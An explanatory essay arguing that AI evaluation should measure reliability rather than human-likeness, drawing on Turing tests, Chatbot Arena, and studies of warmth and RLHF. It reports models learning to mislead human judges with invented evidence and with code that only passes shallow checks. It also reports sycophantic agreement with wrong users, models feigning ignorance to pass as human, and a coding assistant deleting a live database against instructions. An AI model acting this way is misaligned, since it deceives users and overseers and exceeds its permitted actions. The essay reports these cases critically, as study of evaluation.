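# Measuring AI by reliability instead of human-likeness

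## What human-likeness benchmarks measure, and what reliability means

Researchers, developers and buyers compare AI systems largely by benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard test made up of a fixed collection of tasks, the data that go with them, and a rule for turning a system's outputs into a score. ImageNet, one of the most influential, is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a system scores by naming what each one shows. Few people need a machine that sorts pictures into exactly ImageNet's categories. Nguyen (2026) explains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that such a test is valuable as a proxy, because people take a high score as evidence that the system will also cope with images and tasks outside the test.

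A score also steers development, because developers can compare methods, scale up the ones that raise it and drop the rest. They have a financial incentive to do this too, since rank on a leaderboard (a public table of scores) correlates with commercial adoption, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports an argument that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that already suit its particular features. Nguyen adds that systems can exploit a metric once it becomes a target, and can score well for the wrong reason. For example, image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. The choice of what a benchmark counts as success matters because developers will tend to produce more of it.

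### Three human-likeness targets

Many tests define success by reference to people. On these human-likeness tests, a system scores well if it resembles people, if people prefer it, or if it matches human scores.

The imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) describes an interrogator who puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks what will happen when a machine takes the man's part. In the later, more common version, known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute games of this kind for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and interrogators picked the language model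 GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human persona, as the human 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen say the game measures "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing.

In other tests, people choose the output they like better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for one. The site ranks the models using these votes, but a visitor can vote without knowing whether either answer is right.

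The remaining target is to match people's scores on exams. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. Claims of "human-level" performance likewise mean that a system scored about as well as some group of people. Because exams have answer keys, this target comes closer to measuring correctness than a vote or a guessing game does, but people's scores still set the pass mark. A system that scores as well as trainee lawyers probably makes about as many mistakes as they do on those questions, but it may make different ones, and that many may be too many for the job at hand.

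The alternative is an objective target, a standard fixed before the test that an evaluator can check without asking whether the output seems human or pleasing. For example, an evaluator can check whether a refund went to the right customer for the right amount, or whether a cited page contains the figure. The checking is objective, but people still have to choose the standard, and that choice reflects their values.

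### What Turing claimed

Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to deserve discussion, with a clearer one. He never offered it as a measure of dependability, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed one. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes, a mark that a machine could meet while losing most of its games.

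Turing also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it loses the game. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can nevertheless play satisfactorily. Failing the game therefore doesn't show that a machine can't think, though passing is some evidence that it can. Turing didn't want machines to resemble people for its own sake either. He had the players communicate in type because he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh.

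In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and about 30 seconds later receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Whatever Turing meant by the error, a machine might give itself away in this game by answering instantly and correctly, while a slow, wrong answer would do it no harm.

Commentators did more than Turing to turn the game into a test. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* notes that Turing was always careful to write of a "game", and that calling it a test considerably extends his claims. Others take him more literally and read him as setting a goal for a research programme. The best-known attack on the test starts from that reading.

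### The case against imitation as a goal

In 1995 Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argued that AI researchers should abandon the Turing test. Both worked in AI, and they accepted that Turing had not meant to define intelligence. One of their objections was that the test looks for the absence of a difference between two players, so a judge who finds none may have met a convincing machine or may have asked the wrong questions. Psychology students learn early not to design experiments that way. Jones and Bergen later partly addressed this problem by including ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which their interrogators usually detected. This shows that the judges could detect a weak chatbot, but not that better judges would have failed to detect the strong one.

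Hayes and Ford also complained that the test cannot measure partial progress, since a player who slips up in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose. This seems overstated, because a machine's win rate over many games can rise or fall gradually, and Turing stated his own prediction as a rate. The bigger problem is that the rate depends on the particular set of judges as well as the machine.

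Hayes and Ford's objection to what a machine must do to win is harder to answer. It has to hide any talent that people lack and constantly manage the impression it makes. The winner of the Loebner competition, an early contest based on Turing's game, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then backspaced to correct it at human typing speed. In the same contest, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-written, informative paragraphs. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, had already argued that the competition had no clear purpose. Hayes and Ford thought it did serve a purpose, but a bad one, which was to make an "artificial con artist". They pointed out that useful programs are often valuable because they are unlike people, and that there is no shortage of human beings. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, similarly concluded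 that computers should interact with people rather than imitate them.

Hayes and Ford compare AI to the history of flight. Early inventors attached beaks to their machines and tried to make wings that flapped. Hayes and Ford concede that this made sense at the time, since birds were the only working example and nobody knew which of their features mattered. Progress came when engineers pursued functional goals instead. The Wright brothers solved the problems of power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and the control of pitch and yaw one at a time, using unbirdlike devices such as box kites and launch catapults. No aircraft would pass a Turing test for flight, and aircraft may never be able to do some things that birds do, such as land on a branch. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same point in their standard AI textbook, where they observe that aeronautical engineers do not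 define their aim as building machines that could fool pigeons into taking them for pigeons.

The comparison is weaker where success is hard to judge. Anyone can see whether an aeroplane is in the air, but it can be hard to say whether legal advice is good, and where nobody can state the function, human opinion may be the only yardstick. The comparison also concerns what engineers should build, and applying it to how buyers should test requires a further argument. Hayes and Ford come close to making that argument when they defend expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge in one narrow field. Critics called these programs brittle because they worked only in their intended domain. Hayes and Ford replied that hardly anyone would make that complaint about any other machine.

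### Reliability, capability and average accuracy

Engineers have a settled definition of reliability. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines it in *reliability* (2014) as the ability to "perform a required function under given conditions for a given time interval". The function, conditions and interval must all be stated. According to IEC's *reliability of an item* (2023), the conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its environment and its maintenance, and the interval can be measured in clock time, distance run or operating cycles.

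Cycles suit AI well because one task is a natural unit of use. For an AI system that handles refunds for a shop, the required function might be to pay every refund the shop's policy allows and no others. The conditions might be requests in English with access to the live order records, and the interval might be the next thousand requests. An AI system's reliability is then how dependably it does a stated task under stated conditions over repeated use.

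The IEC has a separate entry for *reliability* as a measured quantity, which defines it as the probability, R(t), that an item performs as required throughout a period of length t. If a system succeeds at each task with probability p, and failures are independent, the probability that it completes n tasks without a failure is pⁿ. At 99% per task, that is about 37% for a hundred tasks. Failures that cluster on certain kinds of request would change this figure, but a system with a nearly perfect score on single tasks can still be more likely than not to fail at least once in a day's work.

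Capability is a different property. It is what a system can do at least some of the time, so one success is enough to show it. Average accuracy, the share of test tasks a system gets right, is more informative than a single success, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that it still leaves out a lot. The paper studies agents, AI systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as searching, editing files or issuing refunds. Suppose two agents each average 70% on the same ten tasks. One always completes the same seven and fails the other three, while the other has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. The first agent's owner can give the three failed tasks to a person, but the second's owner can't predict which task will fail next.

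Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times, taking the success rate p̂ on each, and averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.16. An agent that failed every task on every run would also score 1, because the measure excludes accuracy by design. An engineer would not call such an agent reliable, since it never performs the required function. Consistency is therefore only one part of reliability, and testers have to report it alongside correctness.

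Their full scheme, which they draw from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, has four parts:

- consistency, or behaving the same way on repeated runs;
- robustness, or holding up when wording, data formats or tools change;
- predictability, or giving confidence estimates that match actual success;
- safety, in the narrow sense of limits on how much harm a failure does.

They keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An accuracy score would count that as one failed task, the same as an answer in the wrong format.

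Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that about two years of rising accuracy had brought only small improvements in reliability. The size of the gap today is uncertain because the study used only two benchmarks and doesn't cover models released later in 2026. But it does show that accuracy can improve much more than reliability. The same group wrote in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to act alone.

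### Ground truth and grounding

Measuring either accuracy or reliability requires a standard for what counts as correct. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". A test can only compare an answer with what its makers have accepted as true. The accepted result used to grade an answer is usually called the ground truth, and it can be wrong. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in a customer-service benchmark that made agents look overconfident when they had been confident and right.

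A system's claim is grounded when identifiable evidence supports it, such as a document, a tool's output or an observation. Philosophers also use the word, as in "symbol grounding", for the way words or internal representations get their meaning through connection with perception and action, which Nguyen discusses as one theory of understanding. In the evidential sense, a claim can be true but ungrounded, as when a system gives the right date of a treaty without offering evidence, or grounded but false, as when the document it cites is wrong. An evaluator therefore has to check truth and grounding separately. Outside a test, users usually have no answer key, and the evidence may be all they can inspect.

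In an objective evaluation, the evaluator first writes down the task, the conditions and the failures that users can tolerate, then decides what will count as correct and as adequate evidence. The evaluator next chooses a test and a scoring rule, and repeats the test under varied conditions enough times to support the intended claim. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) sets out a similar order for language models: setting objectives and choosing a benchmark, running the test, then analyzing and reporting the results. The evaluator still has to compare the results with what happens in real use.

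## Does sounding human or pleasing people predict being right?

Researchers have tested several versions of the idea that systems that sound more human or please people more also tend to be right more often, and the evidence against it is stronger for sounding human than for pleasing people. If the idea held, a human-likeness score could be useful even to a buyer who only wants correct answers. There is some reason to expect a link, since a system that talked nonsense would presumably neither pass for a person nor win many votes.

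### What judges go by in a Turing test

The experiment in which GPT-4.5 usually passed for human has since appeared in full as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The paper gives enough detail to show what the interrogators were reacting to. The study recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, for a total of 284 participants. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the human and gave a reason. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person, so a rate of 50% means the interrogators did no better than chance.

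The main models played under two sets of instructions. The short version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. The long version also gave it a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the character and 36% without it. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% and 38%. Nobody measured how accurate the models' answers were. But GPT-4.5 had learned the same things in both cases, so greater knowledge can't explain why its win rate doubled.

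The two weakest players were GPT-4o without a character, which won 21% of its games, and ELIZA, which won 23%. ELIZA follows a short list of rules for turning a person's statements back into questions and has no knowledge of the world, so a scale that puts it level with GPT-4o is not measuring knowledge. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an earlier experiment with one witness at a time, GPT-4o played a character and passed 77% of the time, compared with 71% for real people. The same model can therefore score near the bottom or the top, depending on its instructions and the format of the game.

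Interrogators mostly didn't ask questions that could have shown whether a witness was right. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for their verdicts were linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%), and many said they could just tell.

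Interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they rested on what a witness did not know, and one interrogator picked out the human because that witness had made an error. Jones and Bergen conclude that a modern model has to appear ignorant of things that most people don't know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen went further and said the models won because they made mistakes like a human would. The published data support this only indirectly. They show that interrogators who took ignorance as a sign of humanity were often right, but not how many of the models' wins involved a mistake. There is still a clear incentive for a model to appear ignorant, since a correct answer to an obscure question can make a machine lose the game, much like the sum in Turing's example.

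Jones and Bergen reject the idea that the models win by simple tricks alone. Every game sets the model against a real person, so to pass it has to seem more human than about half of the people it meets. The test therefore does measure something. On their account, it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or fails to fit their idea of an AI. That would explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people at seeming human. Correctness affects the result only when an interrogator happens to check it, and then it may count against the machine.

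Longer games showed a similar pattern. In a follow-up with 205 Prolific workers and 396 fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, but GPT-4.5 had won 76% of its games against Prolific workers. This comparison is rough because the games differed in length.

Other recent versions show how much depends on the medium and the kind of imitation:

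- In spoken conversation, tested in *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took GPT-4o for a human in 26% of English cases and no system in more than 38%, against 87% for human speakers. A system may give itself away by its voice even if everything it says is true.
- In simulated social-media discussions, *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that Llama 3 70B imitated people better than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the stronger model on standard tests of knowledge.
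- Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had a system imitate one particular person. Interrogators chose it over that person's own friends in 7 of 10 rounds, too few to rule out chance. In a baseline study with human players only, people told a friend from an impostor by writing style, personality and biographical facts.

### Comparing imitation with performance

A more direct test would score many systems on both imitation and performance and check whether the scores correlate. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports on 72,191 tests of answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, with 1,916 human judges. The three language tasks were captioning photographs, word association and conversation. The three visual tasks were naming an image's dominant colour, listing the objects in it and predicting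 where people look. In most tests, a judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and had to say whether it came from a person or a machine.

The study summarises the verdicts as "imitation detectability":

D = ½ [P(H|H) + P(M|M)]

Here P(H|H) is the share of human answers that judges called human, and P(M|M) is the share of machine answers that they called machine. D is 1 when judges are always right and 0.5 when they can't tell the difference. For the three language tasks, D was 0.57, 0.53 and 0.57.

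Zhang and colleagues report that the ability to imitate people had minimal correlation with conventional measures of performance. An earlier version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, shows that this finding comes from image captioning alone, using two standard measures of caption quality, BLEU and CIDEr. The captioning system GIT scored higher on these than BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for human. BLIP and a third system, OFA, passed for human about equally well but had different caption scores.

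This result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the captioning task covered only nine systems. With nine data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. Second, BLEU and CIDEr measure how much a caption overlaps with captions that people wrote. They are therefore partly measures of human-likeness, and a caption can score badly on them while describing the picture well. The comparison shows that two measures based on human answers can disagree, but it doesn't show how either relates to accuracy.

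Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to sort captions into human and machine. It correctly identified 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones, while human judges managed 67% and 46%. The classifier used only the wording of the captions and never saw the photographs, so it could not check whether a caption was true.

When people are wrong, a machine also logically can't both imitate their answer and be right. The study illustrates this with a picture of a mostly hidden dog. If people mistake the dog for a wolf, a machine has to make the same mistake to imitate them well.

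Many of the 37 systems are old. They include GPT-3 and BlenderBot, an early Facebook chatbot, though a few tests used models as recent as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. BlenderBot was among the best at passing for human. When two AI systems talked to each other, judges took BlenderBot for a human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for real people talking to each other. In a separate live test, judges could question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo directly, and they told the two apart every time, partly because the model could easily discuss technical terms from chemistry and physics that most people don't know. Judges made some mistakes with a later Llama model that had its safeguards turned off.

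In the newer results, GPT-4o's detectability was between 0.44 and 0.56 on all six tasks, which is close to chance. If the best current systems all score around 0.5, an imitation test can't rank them by accuracy or anything else.

### Falsehoods learned from human text

Training can also lead a language model to imitate people's mistakes. The model first learns to predict the next words in text that people wrote, so when people often write something false, the false version may be the most likely continuation. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to measure this. It contains 817 questions on which some people hold mistaken beliefs, such as that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they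 were better at reproducing what people write.

GPT-3's low score of 58% probably understates how truthful it was in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues tried out draft questions on it and dropped many that it answered correctly. The trend with size also did not last. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model scored only slightly better than its predecessor on *TruthfulQA* after the first stage of training, but much better after further training on human feedback. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja exposed a flaw in one multiple-choice version of the test by showing that simple rules could pick the right option about 80% of the time without seeing the question.

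Imitating human text passed on human errors, but developers corrected a good share of them, with help from people's judgements about which answers were better. This counts against any simple claim that human approval leads models away from the truth.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Further training can also make a model less truthful. Companies increasingly give their chatbots friendly personalities. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how a friendly personality affects a model's answers. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. If these habits tend to occur alongside warm language in human writing, a model that learns to sound warm may pick them up too.

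Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Finally, they asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions (from *TruthfulQA*), conspiracy theories and medicine.

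The warm versions' error rates were higher than the originals' on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on *TruthfulQA*, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. These are large increases, since the original models had error rates of 4% to 35%. The study's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages for plain questions.

The gap widened when the user sounded sad or stated a wrong belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London.

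| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm version (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, which put the gap for plain questions at 6.8 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. This suggests that the problem is more a tendency to avoid contradicting someone who seems vulnerable or has already taken a position than friendliness in general. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user's mistaken views.

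Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the five models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the main effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm instead of fine-tuning it had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

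The change mostly did not show up on standard benchmarks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b, the smallest model, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Both tests have objective answer keys, but to catch a problem like this, a test also has to include the conditions that cause it, which here meant open-ended questions, preferably from users who are upset or mistaken.

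The experiment is good evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy, because it changed the style of each model and compared the result with the original. But warmth is only one human-like trait, since people can also be cold and blunt, and it isn't what wins Turing tests, where some rudeness helped ELIZA. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect, and they suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might avoid it. Commercial developers may already make models warm with less loss of accuracy. The study also doesn't compare products, so a buyer can't infer that the friendlier of two chatbots is less accurate.

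### Approval and persuasion

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The improvement on *TruthfulQA* suggests that this works well when raters can recognise a false answer. When they can't, a false answer that looks right earns the same reward as a correct one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made models better at convincing human judges, but no better at answering questions about long passages or solving programming problems. The judges had three to ten minutes to assess each answer or program, and answer keys and test programs showed which were correct. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for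 the programs.

Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. On the reading questions, they learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and more consistent-sounding arguments. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple checks people tended to run but failed on other inputs. The models were small and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may be different in a large company's training process. But many users also spend only a few minutes on an answer, and they rarely have an answer key to check it against.

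On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model more flattering and more willing to endorse bad ideas, and it withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI published no figures on how the update affected factual accuracy, so the episode is stronger evidence that users' approval doesn't guarantee good advice than that it doesn't guarantee correct facts.

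### What arena votes measure

The best-known public measure of approval is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. It turns visitors' votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β and estimates the probability that A beats B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The strengths are the values that best fit all the votes. They reflect whatever voters respond to, which could be accuracy, length, tone or layout.

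The arena's own researchers investigated this in *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024). They added terms to the formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, to estimate how much these affected votes and remove their effect from the ranking. Length mattered most by far. After this adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. The arena made the style-controlled ranking its default in 2025.

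This adjustment is an improvement, but it can't make votes measure correctness. It only removes the effects of features that someone thought to count, so the effects of a confident tone or invented evidence would remain. It could also remove too much, since some answers are longer because they explain more. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully separate style from substance.

Companies can also choose what to enter. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place. Meta had tuned it for conversation, and the public could not download it. When the arena added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. Shortly afterwards, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release. The paper argued that a few large companies could test many variants and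 publish only the best, and that these companies also received far more of the arena's data, which they could use for training. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

Picking the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score even if all the variants are equally good. With 27 equal variants, the highest measured score will average about two standard errors above the true score. The arena replied that the paper contained errors, including a flawed simulation of this effect. It also said that it publishes scores only for models that companies release publicly, and that private testing helps developers find out which version people prefer. Fresh votes after a release should correct the score of a variant that was merely lucky, but not of one that is better at winning votes for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Private testing helps companies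 find those variants too.

### How far the charge holds

Votes carry some information about correctness. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had graduate students judge a sample of the answer pairs that users had voted on, checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters in roughly 72% to 83% of cases, not far below their agreement with each other. However, the sample compared GPT-4 Turbo with two clearly weaker models, and a much better model will tend to win on both accuracy and presentation. The result is weaker evidence about votes between two nearly tied models, which is the comparison most buyers face.

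A large lead in votes is therefore reasonable evidence that one system is better overall, while a small lead may come from style. Passing a Turing test is weaker evidence still, because interrogators seldom check facts and the same model's score can double when it plays a character. Both methods mostly measure something other than accuracy, and neither gives an error rate for any particular task. The evidence doesn't show that human-like or popular systems are generally less accurate. Only the experiments on warmth and RLHF show human-likeness or approval rising while accuracy falls or stays the same.

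## Deciding when human performance belongs in the target

Scores for seeming human or pleasing people are poor measures of accuracy, but an evaluator may still have good reasons to include people in a test. A test can measure how well a system imitates people, competes with them or works with them, and it can use the time people need for a task to measure the task's difficulty. Each use supports a different claim, so the evaluator should choose one before collecting data.

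| Use of people | What the evaluator can learn | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Something to copy | Whether the system's answers vary as people's do | Humour, social judgement, simulated survey respondents |
| A bar to clear | Whether the system does a job with less harm or error than people | Work that people already do |
| A unit of difficulty | How hard a task the system can manage | Tracking progress over several years |
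| A partner in the task | How much better people work with the system | Tools that people use and supervise |

### Copying people where no answer is correct

Whether a joke is funny or a remark is tactless depends on how people take it. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that the right standard for such questions is the spread of answers people give. They distinguish human-level performance, which only requires matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which also reproduces people's doubts, disagreements and typical mistakes.

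Many benchmarks instead store a single "correct" label for each question. To check such labels, Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine published benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility, and gave them to 117 people recruited through Prolific. Participants rated each answer option from 0 to 100, and also their own confidence. On average, they agreed with the benchmark's label 69.7% of the time. On questions about whether a remark was supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is below chance. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labelled unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

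Participants often gave a middling rating and reported high confidence in it, so a rating near 50 doesn't necessarily mean someone was unsure. On some irony and fantasy questions, they split into two confident camps. Neither a single label nor a majority vote shows these patterns.

Suppose 60% of people find a certain joke funny. If the stored label is "funny", a model that always gives that answer gets full marks, while a model that gives it 60% of the time gets 60%. Ying and colleagues would rank the two models the other way round, because only the second reproduces the human split. One of the measures they suggest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

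D = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the share of people who give answer x, and Q(x) is the share of the model's answers that are x. D is zero when the two distributions match. D is infinite for the model that always answers "funny", because that model never gives an answer that 40% of people give.

Which model is better depends on the job. A researcher who wants simulated survey respondents needs the second model. But a verdict that changes from one attempt to the next would be little help to someone who asks whether the joke will suit a wedding speech. A more useful reply might be that about six people in ten would laugh, which an evaluator can check against a survey. Human opinion is then the ground truth, and the system can predict it correctly without behaving like a person.

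The survey needs enough respondents, though. Ying and colleagues collected about ten ratings per question, which is enough to show that a label is doubtful but too few to estimate the distribution of answers precisely. If the true split is 60 to 40, the share found among ten people has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The evaluator also has to decide whose opinions count, and to separate real disagreement from confusion over a badly worded question. Even when a survey is precise, the popular answer can be wrong. Ying and colleagues accept that developers should not build racial or gender prejudice into a system just because people have it. They think the spread of human answers can be informative even on some questions with a correct answer, because disagreements and mistakes show how people perceive and reason. But they say copying human errors may be counterproductive for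 work such as proving theorems or predicting protein structures.

### Robustness and predictability

One argument for resemblance, even where answers are right or wrong, is that learning from people can make a system more robust. Ying and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Joshua Peterson and colleagues had many people label each photograph in a set of small images. Image classifiers trained on the full spread of labels performed better on unfamiliar images, and on images altered to fool them, than classifiers trained on the majority label. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures to adjust how vision models represent images. The adjusted models grouped objects more as people do and performed better on images unlike those in their training data.

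Both teams used human judgements in training and then tested the models' accuracy. Their results are a good reason for developers to train on such data, at least for images. An evaluator can measure robustness directly, without scoring the resemblance to humans that may have produced it.

The other argument is that people can work more safely with a system whose mistakes they can foresee. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people predict a model's performance on other questions after seeing it answer one. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted the more capable models with questions those models got wrong.

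This is a weakness in any score that averages over questions the evaluator picked. But people can learn to predict a system that doesn't think as they do. They can learn, for example, that a calculator is reliable for long division but can't judge what is tactful. An evaluator who cares whether mistakes are foreseeable can ask users to predict them and count how often the users are right.

### Building a human baseline

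Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same task. The description matters because "human performance" has no single value. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 baselines from AI evaluations and found that many were too loosely designed or too poorly documented to support firm comparisons.

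The evaluator first has to decide whose performance to use as the baseline. If a system may take over work from claims handlers, the baseline should come from claims handlers, since crowd workers would probably set it too low and the firm's best specialist would set it too high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to do software tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Readers can use these details to judge whether the comparison suits their purpose.

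The more people's performance varies, the more people the evaluator needs. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts take between about a third and three times a task's true length. Under its statistical model, averaging four people's times would narrow that range to within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length. Most evaluators can afford more people or more tasks but not both, and a baseline from three people on a hundred tasks mainly describes how those three people perform.

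How people are paid affects how hard they try. Ying and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour regardless of their answers, which is reasonable for collecting opinions. On a hard problem with a correct answer, a flat rate gives people little reason to persist, so a weak human score may reflect boredom. A bonus for correct answers helps, but a bonus for speed may produce more errors. The evaluator should publish the payment terms and how many people gave up.

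People and systems should also have the same instructions, tools and time limits. METR generally gives its professionals the same instructions and resources as the AI agents. This makes the comparison fair, but the professionals have much less context than they would in their own jobs, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. A buyer deciding whether to replace an existing team needs a second baseline from that team's ordinary work, with its usual colleagues, reference books and second checks.

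### When a human bar is fair, too low or irrelevant

Human performance makes most sense as a target when people already do the job and will go on doing it if the machine doesn't. For example, it matters a great deal whether a driverless car injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but the car doesn't need to steer like a person.

In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported about 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or worse. A fair comparison has to cover the same kinds of road, because motorways and city streets have different crash rates, and count the same kinds of crash. Waymo must report even minor bumps to the US road-safety regulator, but the regulator estimates that about 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported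 to police, so comparing Waymo's reports with police records would make human drivers look safer than they are. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, so comparing those is more trustworthy, although Waymo had an interest in the result.

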